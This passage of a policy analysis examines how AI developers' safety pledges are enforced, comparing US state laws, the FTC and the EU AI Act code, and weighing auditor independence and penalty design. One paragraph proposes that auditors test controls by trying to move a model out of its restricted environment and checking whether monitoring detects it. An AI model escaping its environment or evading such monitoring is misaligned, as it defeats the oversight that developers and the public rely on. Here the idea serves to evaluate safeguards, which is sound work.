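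The code avoids the main defect of Climate Challenge, which let a company escape every obligation by leaving, because the Act also binds companies that refused to sign. It is still unclear how willing the Commission will be to use powers that were only four months old in December 2026, especially against American companies, whose government dislikes European regulation.

| Route | Status in early December 2026 | Chance of detection | Penalty |
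|---|---|---|---|
| FTC Act | Investigation confirmed in September | Raised by compulsory documents and testimony | Weak at first, heavy for breaking an order |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January | Raised by incident reports and protected staff | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Will rise through reports and a new office | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
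| Illinois' audit law | Enacted | Raised by compulsory audits | Depends on who acts on the findings |
| California's auditor laws | Enacted in October | Raised if companies have to use validated auditors | None directly |
| EU code and AI Act | Fines possible since August | Raised by official requests and tests | Up to 3% of turnover, or withdrawal of the model |

### How independent are the accord's auditors?

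Whether the 2026 accord's outside auditors will make the signatories keep their promises depends on who appoints the auditors, what they can see and who learns their findings.

Each company chooses and pays its own auditor. An auditor that embarrasses its client may lose the contract, and other developers may hesitate to hire it. Chemical companies also chose their own auditors, but only from accredited firms. The accord has no accreditation for auditors. Anthropic's choice of Accenture as an evaluator shows that a developer can easily end up with an evaluator that also wants to sell the developer's products.

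American law handles the same problem in financial auditing by making a committee of the board, not the managers, responsible for hiring a listed company's auditor. It also bars the auditor from selling the company many other services. The accord already requires an independent board committee, so the signatories could let that committee hire the auditor without waiting for Congress. A stronger arrangement would have the companies pay into a common fund and let someone else assign the auditors.

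Another difficulty is that neither the accord nor the dates agreed in December set a minimum level of access, so a company could restrict its auditor as tightly as OpenAI restricted its first embedded assessors. According to CNA, the White House said in December that the internal team and the auditor would "monitor model safety", which sounds broader than the accord's text.

The auditor's task under the accord is also similar to that of the chemical auditors, whose work did not measurably change emissions. An AI auditor could do better by testing the controls directly, for example by trying to get a model out of its restricted environment and checking whether the company's monitoring raised the alarm. The companies' minimum standards, due in January 2027, could require such tests.

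The report then goes to the board committee, which, according to Baker Botts, reviews the audits and enforces any repairs. The committee can act faster than a court and can see trade secrets that the company would never publish. But its members are directors of the company being audited, and a delayed launch could hurt the shareholders they represent. If the company won't listen, the accord gives the auditor nobody outside it to tell, whereas INPO could send its findings elsewhere when an operator ignored them.

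Some of these reports may reach the government anyway, because the FTC or a state attorney general could demand them. A warning that the directors had ignored would then be damaging evidence. That possibility should make directors take audits more seriously, but it also gives the company's lawyers a reason to ask for mild wording or to argue that the report is confidential legal advice. Requiring auditors to send any serious finding to a regulator would remove most of that temptation, because the company could no longer decide who reads it.

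### Why harder enforcement could backfire

Companies may respond to tougher enforcement by promising less. Suppose a careful company gains 10 from signing a pledge, spends 4 on keeping it, and still has a 10% chance of being found in breach because a clause is unclear or an employee makes a mistake. If the penalty is 20, the company loses 2 on average to penalties and is still 4 better off for signing. If the penalty is 100, it loses 10 on average and is 4 worse off. A penalty meant for careless companies would then deter the careful one from signing too.

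Legal enforcement may already be leading developers to promise less. Meta's refusal to sign the European code fits this pattern. About eight weeks after California began to hold developers to their safety frameworks, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. Anthropic gave a different reason, and the timing may be a coincidence. But a company's lawyers would have good reason to advise keeping ambitious promises out of a document that a prosecutor can enforce.

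Heavy penalties can also make companies less open. If every disclosure like those that OpenAI and Anthropic made in the summer of 2026 led to a large fine, companies might search less thoroughly for incidents or define them more narrowly. Outsiders would then know less about the risks and could be less likely to catch a company that was really cheating.

These are good reasons to be careful about what the law punishes, but they don't make unenforced pledges any better. Climate Challenge required very little of its members, and companies producing about 60% of the electricity industry's output and carbon emissions joined. On average, they did no better at reducing emissions than the companies that stayed out. A smaller group of signatories with real obligations might have achieved more, and the government would at least have known which companies still needed a law.

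A law can also impose duties on companies that promise nothing. California requires a framework from every large developer, and the EU's basic duties apply whether or not a company signs the code. Legislators could set a minimum for what a framework must contain and let companies promise more. Companies might still scale back those extra promises if they could be fined for any failure to meet them.

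Regulators could punish dishonesty about a safety pledge more severely than failure to meet it. California's law already does part of this, since its ban on false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk doesn't apply to statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. A developer that misses its own target and promptly admits it could get time to fix the problem, while one that hides the failure could face a penalty large enough to matter. A careful company would then have little to fear from making an ambitious promise, provided that auditors and regulators can tell an honest mistake from a concealed one.
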